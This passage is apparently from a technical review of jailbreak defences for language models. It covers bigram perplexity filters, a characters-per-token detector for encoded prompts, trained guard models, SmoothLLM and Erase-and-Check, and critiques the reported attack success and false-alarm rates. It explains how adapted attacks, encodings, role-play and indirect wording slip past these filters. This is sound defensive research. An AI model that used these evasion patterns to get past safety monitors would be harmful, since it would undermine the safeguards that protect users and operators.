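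Such a comparison needs the same filter for every target model. Perplexity from a neural language model is awkward for this purpose because the scores depend on which model computes them, as Jain and colleagues' false positive rates show. Boreiko and colleagues instead used a much older kind of language model that consists of counts.

An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens, and a bigram is a sequence of two. A bigram model estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

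P(b | a) = C(ab) / C(a)

Here C(ab) is the number of times token b follows token a in a reference collection of text, and C(a) is the number of times a occurs. If "of" occurs a million times and "the" follows it 200,000 times, the probability of "the" after "of" is 1/5. Practical versions add a small constant to the counts, since a pair that never occurs in the collection would otherwise have a probability of zero, and any text containing it would have infinite perplexity.

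Boreiko and colleagues took their counts from a trillion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The filter moves a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Eight tokens contain seven bigrams, so the perplexity of a window is:

PPL(w₁, …, w₈) = [ 1 / ( P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₂) × … × P(w₈ | w₇) ) ]^(1/7)

The filter rejects the prompt if any window scores above 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass, which means a false positive rate of about 0.1%. They call the 99.9% a true positive rate because they count natural text that passes as a positive. Readers used to attack-detection terminology could easily mistake it for the share of attacks that the filter catches.

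Suppose that every bigram in a window is either fairly ordinary, with a probability of 1/100, or extremely rare, with a probability of one in a billion:

| Ordinary bigrams | Extremely rare bigrams | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1,000 | Passes |
| 5 | 2 | 10,000 | Passes |
| 4 | 3 | 100,000 | Flagged |

In the last row, the inverse probabilities multiply to 100⁴ × (10⁹)³ = 10³⁵, and the seventh root of that is 10⁵, or 100,000. The threshold is therefore lenient enough that a window can contain one or even two extremely rare pairs and still pass if the rest is ordinary. It has to be lenient because real prompts contain unusual names, product codes and typing errors.

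A bigram model is crude compared with GPT-2. Every adjacent pair in "I am going to the end of the first time" is common, so the sentence would pass even though it makes no sense. But the filter is fast and its decisions are easy to check. When it flags a window, an engineer can look up the seven pairs to see which were rare. With a neural model, the engineer gets a probability for each token but no simple explanation of where it came from.

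Boreiko and colleagues then adapted several existing attacks to the filter and ran them on ten models. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for three of them.

| Attack | Type | ASR without the filter | ASR when adjusted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Tries random changes to a suffix and keeps those that help | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Uses gradients to choose the changes to a suffix | 28% | 24% |
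| PAIR | Has an attacking language model rewrite the request in fluent text | 13% | 13% |

The filter reduced the success rates of unadjusted random search and GCG attacks to about zero. (The paper reports an average of 9% for GCG, but its figures for the individual models average 0.9%.) A test using only these attacks would therefore have shown a nearly perfect defence against both. Against the adjusted versions, the filter lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points for random search and four for GCG.

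The ranking of the attacks also depends on whether they are adapted to the filter. In a static test, PAIR would come first because its fluent text is unlikely to trigger the filter, and the other two would score almost nothing. Once every attack is adapted, random search succeeds about six times as often as PAIR, so a reader who saw only the static ranking might wrongly infer that rewriting by a language model is the most dangerous method. The static ranking mostly reflects whether an attack's inventors happened to produce fluent text, which they had no reason to do if they were testing on a model without a filter.

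After adjustment, these three attacks rank in the same order as they do without any filter. Testing with the filter was still useful because it showed that little of random search's 89% depended on strings that a table of word counts would reject, which nobody could have known beforehand.

These results look worse for defenders than those of Jain and colleagues, whose informed attacker mostly failed, but the two experiments are hard to compare directly. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 8.9% of harmless instructions, while Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to flag 0.1% of real text, so the newer attacks faced a much more permissive check. Jain and colleagues also tested only GCG and used a neural model, which scores each token based on everything before it. Still, the 82% result for random search is strong evidence against relying on a perplexity filter lenient enough for ordinary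 users.

The adjusted attacks correspond to those of the rule-aware attacker that Reš and colleagues defined for AlcaTRAz but did not test. Boreiko and colleagues' results suggest how much difference such an attacker can make, at least against a filter based on text statistics.

### Counting characters per token

Some jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher or an encoding that the target model can decode but a filter may not recognize. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects these prompts using the average number of characters per token, a simpler statistic than perplexity.

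The method exploits how most language models split text. A tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a large collection of text. Common words end up as single tokens. Encoded text contains few common sequences, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces.

In Zychlinski and Kainan's example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage of English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags anything below 2.92 characters per token, their threshold for this tokenizer. The calculation adds almost no computation, because the software has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

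Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways:

- binary code
- Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols
- the letter-shifting cipher
- reversed text
- leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits

The tests used tokenizers from four model families, with thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92. Accuracy ranged from 99.1% to 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer and the encoding.

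Accuracy can make a filter look better than it is on a dataset like this, because about five in six prompts were encoded and a filter that flagged everything would have been 83% accurate. With all the encodings together, the lowest accuracy was 99.7%, or roughly 365 errors. If all of these were false alarms, the filter would have flagged about 1.8% of the ordinary prompts, which is still low but six times the overall error rate of 0.3%. Zychlinski and Kainan also appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing. This probably made little difference, because they had only one number to fit and many prompts.

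The larger limitation is that the test measured how well the filter detects encoding, not jailbreaks. The prompts came from general datasets, and no target model answered them, so there is no attack success rate. A programmer who pastes a Base64 string and asks what it contains would probably trigger the filter too.

The filter also misclassifies Chinese and Arabic text as encoded English, because all three have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a check with GPT-2's older tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several fragments. Decoding each fragment separately produces at least one symbol per fragment, so a three-character Chinese greeting that takes six tokens becomes at least twice as long. English text, encoded or not, stays the same length. This check can keep the filter from flagging ordinary Chinese, but the paper does not test encoded Chinese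 or Arabic.

When an encoded passage sits inside an otherwise normal prompt, the normal text dilutes the signal, as it does with perplexity, and Zychlinski and Kainan again propose a sliding window. They illustrate it with a window of five tokens on one mixed prompt but give no false positive rate for this version. A short window is likely to flag more harmless text, since an abbreviation or a foreign name could fill most of it.

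For complete prompts, characters per token distinguished encoded text from plain text better than perplexity did. On three small models, the perplexities of plain and encoded prompts overlapped, but adding characters per token separated them clearly. One probable reason is that some encodings are predictable. Binary code consists of only two digits and spaces, so a language model can predict the next symbol fairly well without decoding the message.

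### What the filters require and what they miss

These filters all compare a prompt with a record of normal text, but they differ in where that record comes from and whether their builders needed examples of attacks.

| Filter | Record of normal text | Examples used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alon and Kamfonas | GPT-2, plus ordinary prompts | GCG attacks, handwritten jailbreaks and ordinary prompts |
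| Jain and colleagues | The target model | Plain harmful requests |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Bigram counts from a trillion tokens | Real text |
| Zychlinski and Kainan | The tokenizer's vocabulary | Plain and encoded prompts |

A filter seller could run most of these filters without access to the target model. The exception is Jain and colleagues' version, which needs the target's probabilities for the prompt's tokens. An application builder who rents a model may not be able to get those probabilities. The builder could substitute a small open-weight model, but would then have to choose a new threshold.

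None of the filters needs a policy on which topics are acceptable, so the same bigram counts would work in a homework helper for children and in a tool for toxicologists. This makes the filters easy to deploy and avoids the false alarms that keyword rules produce over topics like bath bombs. The threshold should still fit the product's traffic, since a service for programmers receives far more code than a recipe assistant does.

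Without a policy, however, the filters have no basis for rejecting a harmful request in ordinary English. Jain and colleagues' filter passes every request in AdvBench by design, so the target's safety training has to refuse them. A jailbreak in fluent prose also passes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports no detections by a perplexity filter in 3,000 trials with such prompts. To stop such a jailbreak, a guard has to analyse what the prompt asks for.

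## Trained guard models: six filters tested on ten attacks

To train a guard model to flag prompts, its builders collect labelled examples of attacks or harmful requests, along with harmless text, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The guard can then respond to meaning and phrasing as well as odd strings, but its decisions depend on which examples the builders chose and what the labels meant.

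### Attack technique and harmful subject matter

Some trained guards detect attack techniques, and others detect harmful subject matter. A technique detector looks for signs that a prompt is meant to override a chatbot's instructions or safety training. It should flag a message that tells a bank's chatbot to drop its rules and write limericks, even though the limericks are harmless. A harm classifier looks for subjects that a policy forbids. It should flag a question about how to make nerve gas, even if the question uses no attack technique.

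Building a technique detector requires examples of past attacks but no content policy, and the detector may miss a new kind of attack. Building a harm classifier requires a list of forbidden subjects and examples of each, but not necessarily any jailbreaks. The classifier may miss a request whose subject is well disguised.

Xin and colleagues tested guards of both types in their 2025 study of jailbreaks and safety filters.

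| Filter | Version in the study | What it detects | What its builders need in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Prompt-Guard-86M, Meta's first release | Technique | Labelled attacks and harmless text |
| InjecGuard | The public 2024 release | Technique | Labelled attacks and harmless text that resembles them |
| OpenAI moderation API | omni-moderation-latest | Harm | A list of harm categories and labelled examples |
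| Llama Guard | Llama Guard or Llama Guard 3 8B | Harm | A list of harm categories and labelled examples |
| o3 | OpenAI's general reasoning model | Harm | A question to put to the model |
| GradSafe | GradSafe-Zero, run on Llama 2 | Harm | Unsafe reference prompts and a model's weights |

The Llama Guard version is uncertain. The paper describes a model built on Llama 2 7B, which fits Meta's original release, but links to the later Llama Guard 3 8B. OpenAI's label "omni-moderation-latest" refers to whichever version the company currently serves, so anyone who repeats the test may get a different model.

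### How each guard judges a prompt

Prompt Guard is a small classifier. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the documentation for the first release, Meta started from a multilingual language model with 86 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary. It trained this model on ordinary web text, user prompts, known attacks and attacks that its own staff had produced. The classifier reads up to 512 tokens and produces a score z for each of three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

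P(label k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. This makes false alarms more likely for long harmless documents, because any segment can trigger one.

InjecGuard works in a similar way, but its developers used a training method that discourages the model from relying on trigger words, a common fault in such classifiers. A classifier that sees the word "ignore" mostly in attacks, for example, may learn to flag the word itself.

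Another design adds a classifier to a sentence-embedding model, which converts text into vectors that are similar when the meanings are similar. *SusFactor* (Silverstein, Golub and colleagues) describes such a guard from 0DIN, a company that runs a bug-bounty programme for jailbreaks. The guard averages the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt and feeds the resulting 1,024-number vector to a small neural network, which outputs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. 0DIN had earlier tuned the embedding model to find duplicate submissions to its programme, so the model could already detect similar jailbreaks.

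Llama Guard is a much larger language model that Meta tuned on a taxonomy of harms such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. It generates a verdict and, if the text is unsafe, the category of harm. An operator can adapt it to different categories by changing its instructions. OpenAI's moderation API also classifies text by category, but it returns a score for each one.

OpenAI did not build o3 as a guard. Xin and colleagues asked it whether each text described harmful behaviour and had it explain its answer. The question included no policy, so o3 relied on the notion of harm it had learned in training. The wording may have caused false alarms, since a neutral account of a massacre describes harmful behaviour. Newer guards such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receive a written policy and reason about whether the text violates it.

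GradSafe uses gradients, and needs a model's weights to compute them. The software pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how each of the model's safety-critical weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. In simplified form:

g(x) = ∇ [ −log p("Sure" | x) ]

score(x) = cosine similarity of g(x) and g(unsafe)

Here x is the prompt, and g(unsafe) is a reference gradient from prompts known to be unsafe. The method relies on the observation that unsafe prompts paired with "Sure" produce similar gradients. Xin and colleagues flagged a prompt if the similarity exceeded 0.25.

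Wang and colleagues class GradSafe as a white-box guard, but Xin and colleagues took the gradients from Llama 2 even when the target was GPT-4o, whose weights they did not have. An application builder could do the same with any suitable open-weight model, though GradSafe would then classify prompts using gradients from a model other than the target.

### The experiment

Xin and colleagues combined five public datasets, removed requests that meant nearly the same thing, and kept 417 harmful requests in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a poem glorifying the Holocaust with a request for one about the Holocaust and the Nazi party. These pairs are a harder test than random harmless prompts because a guard cannot tell the two requests apart by topic alone.

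The ten attacks fall into five types:

- two that optimize the wording of a prompt by automated search
- three that use another language model to write or revise the prompt
- three that obscure the request, for example by splitting it up or placing it in a fictional scene
- one that presents the request as a programming task
- one that approaches the harmful goal over several turns

The targets were five open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, plus GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models were tested with nine attacks and the two commercial models with eight. Only the commercial models were tested with the multi-turn attack. Five of the filters checked both prompts and answers, while GradSafe checked only prompts.

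The study's main finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. Prompt Guard and o3 did best, each letting through fewer than 5% of attempts in most tests. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier research, which tested attacks on models without filters, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

That conclusion is plausible, but the pass rates support it less directly than they seem to. The paper compares each filter's pass rate with the attack's success rate on the undefended model, and colours the result green when the pass rate is lower. However, a pass rate is not the attack's success rate against the defended system. For one target, Mistral-7B, the paper also plots detection rates for successful attacks alone.

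Some of the figures also contradict each other. An attempt passes only if the input filter misses it, so the pass rate cannot exceed the share of prompts the filter missed. Yet in one test on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard reportedly flagged 99% of the prompts and had a pass rate of 29%.

The results for the multi-turn attack also look odd, because every filter's detection rate on these inputs is within three percentage points of its rate on plain harmful requests. Such an attack starts with innocent questions, which should be hard for an input filter to flag. The filters may have received the original request, or a whole conversation that made the goal obvious, instead of each turn as it arrived.

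### The filter that flagged everything

To measure false alarms, Xin and colleagues ran the filters on the 417 harmful requests without any jailbreak and on the 417 harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
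| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Prompt Guard caught almost every attack because it flagged almost every message, so its high catch rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless messages.

The likely cause is the rule Xin and colleagues used, which flagged a prompt if its probabilities for "injection" and "jailbreak" added up to more than 0.99. Meta recommends this sum only for text from third parties, such as web pages and the output of other software. For users' messages, it recommends the jailbreak probability alone, because the injection label covers any instruction directed at a language model, which is suspicious in a web page but normal in a message from a user. Suppose the classifier gives an ordinary request a probability of 0.985 for injection, 0.010 for jailbreak and 0.005 for benign. The sum is 0.995, so the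 study's rule flags the request despite the low probability of a jailbreak.

Other tests support this explanation. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper about a different defence, reports a false positive rate of 0.6% for a Prompt Guard model on the paper's own harmless prompts. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard let through 94% of the prompts from an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, whereas Xin and colleagues report that the same model flagged at least 94% of prompts from that attack. Xin and colleagues' Prompt Guard results therefore reveal little about how the guard performs when used as Meta intended.

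InjecGuard's 47% is also easy to misread, because plain harmful requests are counted as misses. InjecGuard is a detector of attack techniques, and a plain request for bomb-making instructions contains none, so flagging it is a task for a harm classifier.

The study's main finding still holds without Prompt Guard, but it then depends heavily on o3, which flagged one in seven harmless requests. An operator also cannot know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, so to benefit from "at least one filter", the operator would have to run all of them and block any prompt that any of them flagged. Used this way, the five filters other than Prompt Guard would flag between 14% and 43% of the harmless requests, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped.

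Xin and colleagues also did not adapt the attacks to any of the six guards. Meta warns that attackers can write prompts specifically to mislead its Prompt Guard model because the model is public.

### When harmful prompts are rare

Of the six filters, Llama Guard had probably the best balance in this test. It flagged 96% of plain harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones, and its precision was 94%. But half the requests in the test were harmful, and precision depends on that share:

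precision = r × d / [ r × d + (1 − r) × f ]

Here r is the share of prompts that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 5,994 | 93,906 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,090 | 93,910 |

Only 96 of the 6,090 flags (about 1.6%) are correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct at this detection rate.

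Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than this, because most users do not ask about bombs or massacres. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper about filtering encrypted prompts, Llama Guard flagged 11 of 805 general instructions, or 1.4%. At that rate, the 99,900 harmless prompts would cause about 1,365 false alarms, and nearly 7% of all flags would be correct. However, the 96% detection rate applies to undisguised requests. When used as an input filter, Llama Guard detected from about 35% to 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the attack and the target.

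False alarms would do less harm if flagged prompts went to a second check, as Jain and colleagues suggested for perplexity filters. At the study's price of $0.0096 per sample, sending all 100,000 prompts to o3 would cost $960, but sending only the 6,090 that Llama Guard flagged would cost about $58. The second check might not clear every false alarm, because both guards may flag some of the same harmless prompts. It also could not catch the four harmful prompts that Llama Guard missed.

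### Speed

Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per sample and o3 took 7.22, a delay most users would notice. The paper's text gives these numbers in milliseconds, but its table uses seconds, which is more plausible because a reasoning model could hardly answer in seven milliseconds. The timings cover both the input and output checks and come from the multi-turn attack, so checking one short prompt may be faster.

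Two of the timings look specific to this study's setup. Prompt Guard took nearly eight times as long as Llama Guard, although it has about a hundredth as many parameters. GradSafe took more than 40 seconds. Wang and colleagues found that most guards in their benchmark added no more than about half a second, and they did not list GradSafe among the slow exceptions. Different hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

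Wang and colleagues also found that an input guard sometimes reduces the average response time, because the target model generates no answer to a blocked prompt, while an output guard has to wait for the answer. Reasoning before the verdict improved protection in their tests but added considerable delay. When used on inputs, GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, reduced the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 13.5%. The original Llama Guard, based on Llama 2, reduced it only to 22.7% but added almost no delay.

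### Newer guards

Meta now offers Prompt Guard 2 for download. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the new model is designed to detect only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Meta dropped the injection label because it was too broad to be useful, and changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text.

On a private benchmark, at a 1% false positive rate, Meta found that the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, barely changed, from 0.987 to 0.998. It can be close to 1 even if a few harmless prompts score higher than most attacks. Under a strict limit on false positives, the scores of those few prompts determine the threshold.

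The 1% rate applies only to Meta's own harmless examples, and Corll found a far higher one on documents about security.

Silverstein and colleagues compared several guards with SusFactor on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. This is a vendor's evaluation of its own product. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of attacks that the guard missed, since no target model answered the prompts.

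| Guard | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.2% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.1% | 23% |
| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 32.8% | 17.5% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed about 80% of the fluent prompts written by an attacking language model. This fits its narrow purpose, because a request presented as research for a history book does not openly tell the model to disregard anything. SusFactor's lead did not hold on a second benchmark, where WildGuard, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI, caught more harmful prompts (85.0% against 74.4%) with fewer false alarms (5.4% against 12.2%).

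Silverstein and colleagues also trained a version of SusFactor without the 3,426 attacks from 0DIN's bug-bounty programme, which made up 5% of the training data. The share of missed attacks rose from 12.1% to 77.5%. Recent attacks are probably valuable training data, but 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing this, and the researchers trained each version only once. Both versions used the same fixed threshold. Without the extra attacks, the classifier flagged hardly anything, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

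False positive rates for current guards vary greatly with the choice of harmless prompts. OR-Bench, for instance, contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and researchers often test separately on its thousand hardest. *Exstill* (2026), which presents competing guards, reports results on that harder set.

| Guard | Harmless prompts | Flagged | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1,000 from OR-Bench | 2.2% | *HE-Guardrail* |
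| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100 from JailbreakBench | 23% | Silverstein and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Those in a second benchmark, WildGuardTest | 3.8% | Silverstein and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | The paper's own set | 0.1% | *GuardrailAgent* |
| Qwen3Guard, two sizes | The hardest 1,000 in OR-Bench | 73% and 82% | *Exstill* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | The hardest 1,000 in OR-Bench | 90.5% | *Exstill* |

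The same Llama Guard 3 model flagged 3.8% of one set and 23% of another, so a difference between two guards' published rates may reflect the test prompts more than the guards. A guard with a very low rate can also be weak at detecting attacks. Llama Guard 4, which flagged 0.1%, detected between 49% and 100% of attacks in the same paper, depending on the type.

Published benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy of a guard trained on similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on 145 new ones.

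The drop may be partly due to how the new prompts were labeled. One of them asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and there is good reason to allow it. The type of prompt may also help explain Young's finding that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 21.8% of the harmful prompts. Most of those prompts came from jailbreak collections, and many were role-play scenarios, in which a harm classifier may detect no forbidden subject.

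Young also found that two guards built on language models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, which a conventional classifier cannot do. Nvidia's guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's in 11.1%.

### Direct and indirect wording

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how well guards detect the harmful requests that the target model would answer rather than refuse. Each of the 647 requests tested had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, and most of those answers were harmful.

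Karne set every guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats. The last column below covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when the wording was softer.

| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 99% | 245 |
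| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 76% | 153 |

Llama Guard 3 does well on the blunt requests, but Gemma refuses nearly all of those without a guard. Llama Guard 3 missed more than nine in ten of the requests where a guard could make a difference. These were single questions in plain English, with no jailbreak technique for Prompt Guard to detect.

Combining guards helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. Karne tested pairs that flagged a prompt if either guard did. With the combined false positive rate held to 1%, no pair was better than the best single guard. This is another reason to doubt that "at least one filter" is a practical defence.

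Karne also left the text unchanged and shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations by the average difference between those for indirect and blunt versions of a request. This raised the share of indirect requests that Qwen3Guard flagged, among those Gemma answers, from 26% to 100%. The same kind of shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so Qwen3Guard evidently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

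Further training reduced this weakness but caused false alarms. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and it then caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. It also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training data was harmful. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings lowered this to 1.1%, with detection still at 89%.

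The retrained guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 0.4% before any retraining. Karne tried to correct this with harmless examples from OR-Bench, but they hardly helped, and the guard's detection of requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 3.5%. OR-Bench labels indirect, sensitive-sounding language as safe, so the guard had learned to classify that style as safe. A different set of examples, in which harmless requests with alarming words appeared in every wording, worked better when combined with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text. False alarms fell to 4.8%, and detection of persuasive requests fell only to 23%.

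## Altered copies and conversation monitors: six defences audited in 2026

A trained guard usually reads a prompt once, as the user wrote it. Other defences make several altered copies of the prompt and compare the results, or follow a conversation and add up small signs of harm. Some come with a mathematical guarantee that holds only if the attack meets a precondition.

In 2026, Pratap and colleagues audited whether the assumptions behind six defences hold for semantic jailbreaks. For each defence, they identified the assumption, predicted what the data would look like if it were false, and compared the prediction with the results.

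| Defence | Assumption | Prediction if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | The attack success rate (ASR) does not fall |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack is a short string at the end of the prompt | The ASR is the same however much text the defence deletes |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding words and refilling the gaps removes the attack | Results follow the target model's own tendency to refuse |
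| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks attacks but preserves harmless requests | The ASR stays level or rises |
| Sequential monitor | Evidence of harm builds up from turn to turn | The monitor raises few alarms, or raises them late |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | The filter detects almost nothing |

The audit tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a workstation, using Ollama, a program for running models locally. The 100 jailbreak prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers. The attacker had black-box access and did not know which defence was in place. Llama Guard 3 was the judge, and three people checked some of its verdicts. The audit produced 13,800 records, many of them repeats of the same prompts with different settings.

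### SmoothLLM: changed characters and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that the suffixes GCG produces are fragile. Randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters can reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence does not need to know whether a prompt contains a suffix, because it changes characters throughout the text:

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each.
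2. The target model answers every copy.
3. A checker, which is part of the defence, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the user receives one of them at random. Otherwise, the user receives one of the others.

The probability that the defence works depends on α, the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model:

P(defence works) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

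Here t is the number of copies that fail, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Voting strengthens whatever result most copies produce, so with ten copies the defence works about 95% of the time when α = 0.7 but only about 3% of the time when α = 0.2, which is worse than sending a single altered copy.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change and works if fewer do. The prompts they generated for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of a prompt's characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If five changes are enough to break the attack, α is close to 1 and the defence almost always works.

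Real attacks do not have such a sharp cutoff. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the cutoff with probabilities estimated from observed attacks, which makes the guarantee more realistic but also makes it depend on the attacks and models in the data. The analysis covered only models with seven billion parameters.

SmoothLLM's guarantee does not cover a role-play several hundred words long, because a capable language model, like a human reader, can still follow the story when one character in ten is wrong. The defence may still have some effect on such prompts. Robey and colleagues found that it halved the success rate of PAIR's fluent prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4.

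In the audit, SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters changed. The average ASR across the six models was 13.33% without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the ASR rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupted the wording that normally triggers a refusal. The majority vote could also raise the ASR on its own. If a borderline prompt succeeds on 70% of single tries, a majority of ten copies would succeed about 85% of the time. The audit did not test either explanation.

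SmoothLLM also makes the target model answer every request N times, and the altered text makes some harmless questions harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues avoided much of this loss by returning an answer to the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak.

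### Erase-and-Check: a guarantee that depends on another filter

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erase-and-Check, a defence built around an existing safety filter. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defence blocks the prompt.

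The guarantee follows directly from this procedure. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens to get it through. Deleting exactly that many tokens restores the original request, which the filter flags. In symbols, with P for the request and s for the suffix:

share of P + s that Erase-and-Check flags ≥ share of P that the filter flags, for every s of at most d tokens

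This guarantee holds for any suffix, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate the guaranteed detection rate just by running the filter on harmful requests without suffixes. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task, although the classifier was tested on only 120 requests, which were similar to its training data.

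Erase-and-Check guarantees detection only if the attack is a suffix of at most d tokens and the filter flags the request without the suffix. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 15% of the indirectly worded requests in Karne's test, so Erase-and-Check with that filter and threshold could guarantee detection of at most 15% of them.

Kumar and colleagues extended the method to attacks elsewhere in the prompt, but the extension requires many more checks. For an unbroken string at an unknown position, the number of checks grows with the prompt's length times d. For tokens scattered through the prompt, the defence must try every combination. With a limit of only six scattered tokens, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt.

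More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is harmless, but deleting its end leaves "How do I build a bomb". Kumar and colleagues nevertheless found that Erase-and-Check, in suffix mode with limits of up to 30 tokens, passed at least 97% of safe prompts generated with ChatGPT. A later comparison found a much higher false-alarm rate on ordinary instructions.

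The audit deleted far more text, up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average). The average ASR was 13.16% at all three depths, almost the same as with no defence. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the attacks had no removable part. If a long role-play sets up its characters and rules at the start, deleting the second half may leave most of the attack intact.

This result fits their prediction, but some details conflict with the published algorithm. In 283 of the 1,800 records, every shortened version was labelled "unsafe", and Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. The algorithm blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, so it should have blocked all 91. "Unsafe" may refer to the target model's answers instead of the filter's verdicts, in which case the audit tested something other than Erase-and-Check.

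Three separate runs would be unlikely to produce these identical ASRs, because Ollama normally samples answers at random. The auditors may have used one set of answers for all three depths. That would be a reasonable way to isolate the effect of deletion, but the result would be one measurement rather than three.

### Filled gaps and rewritten prompts

SmoothLLM's random changes make harmless prompts harder to understand. Two later defences keep the vote but try to give the target model readable text.

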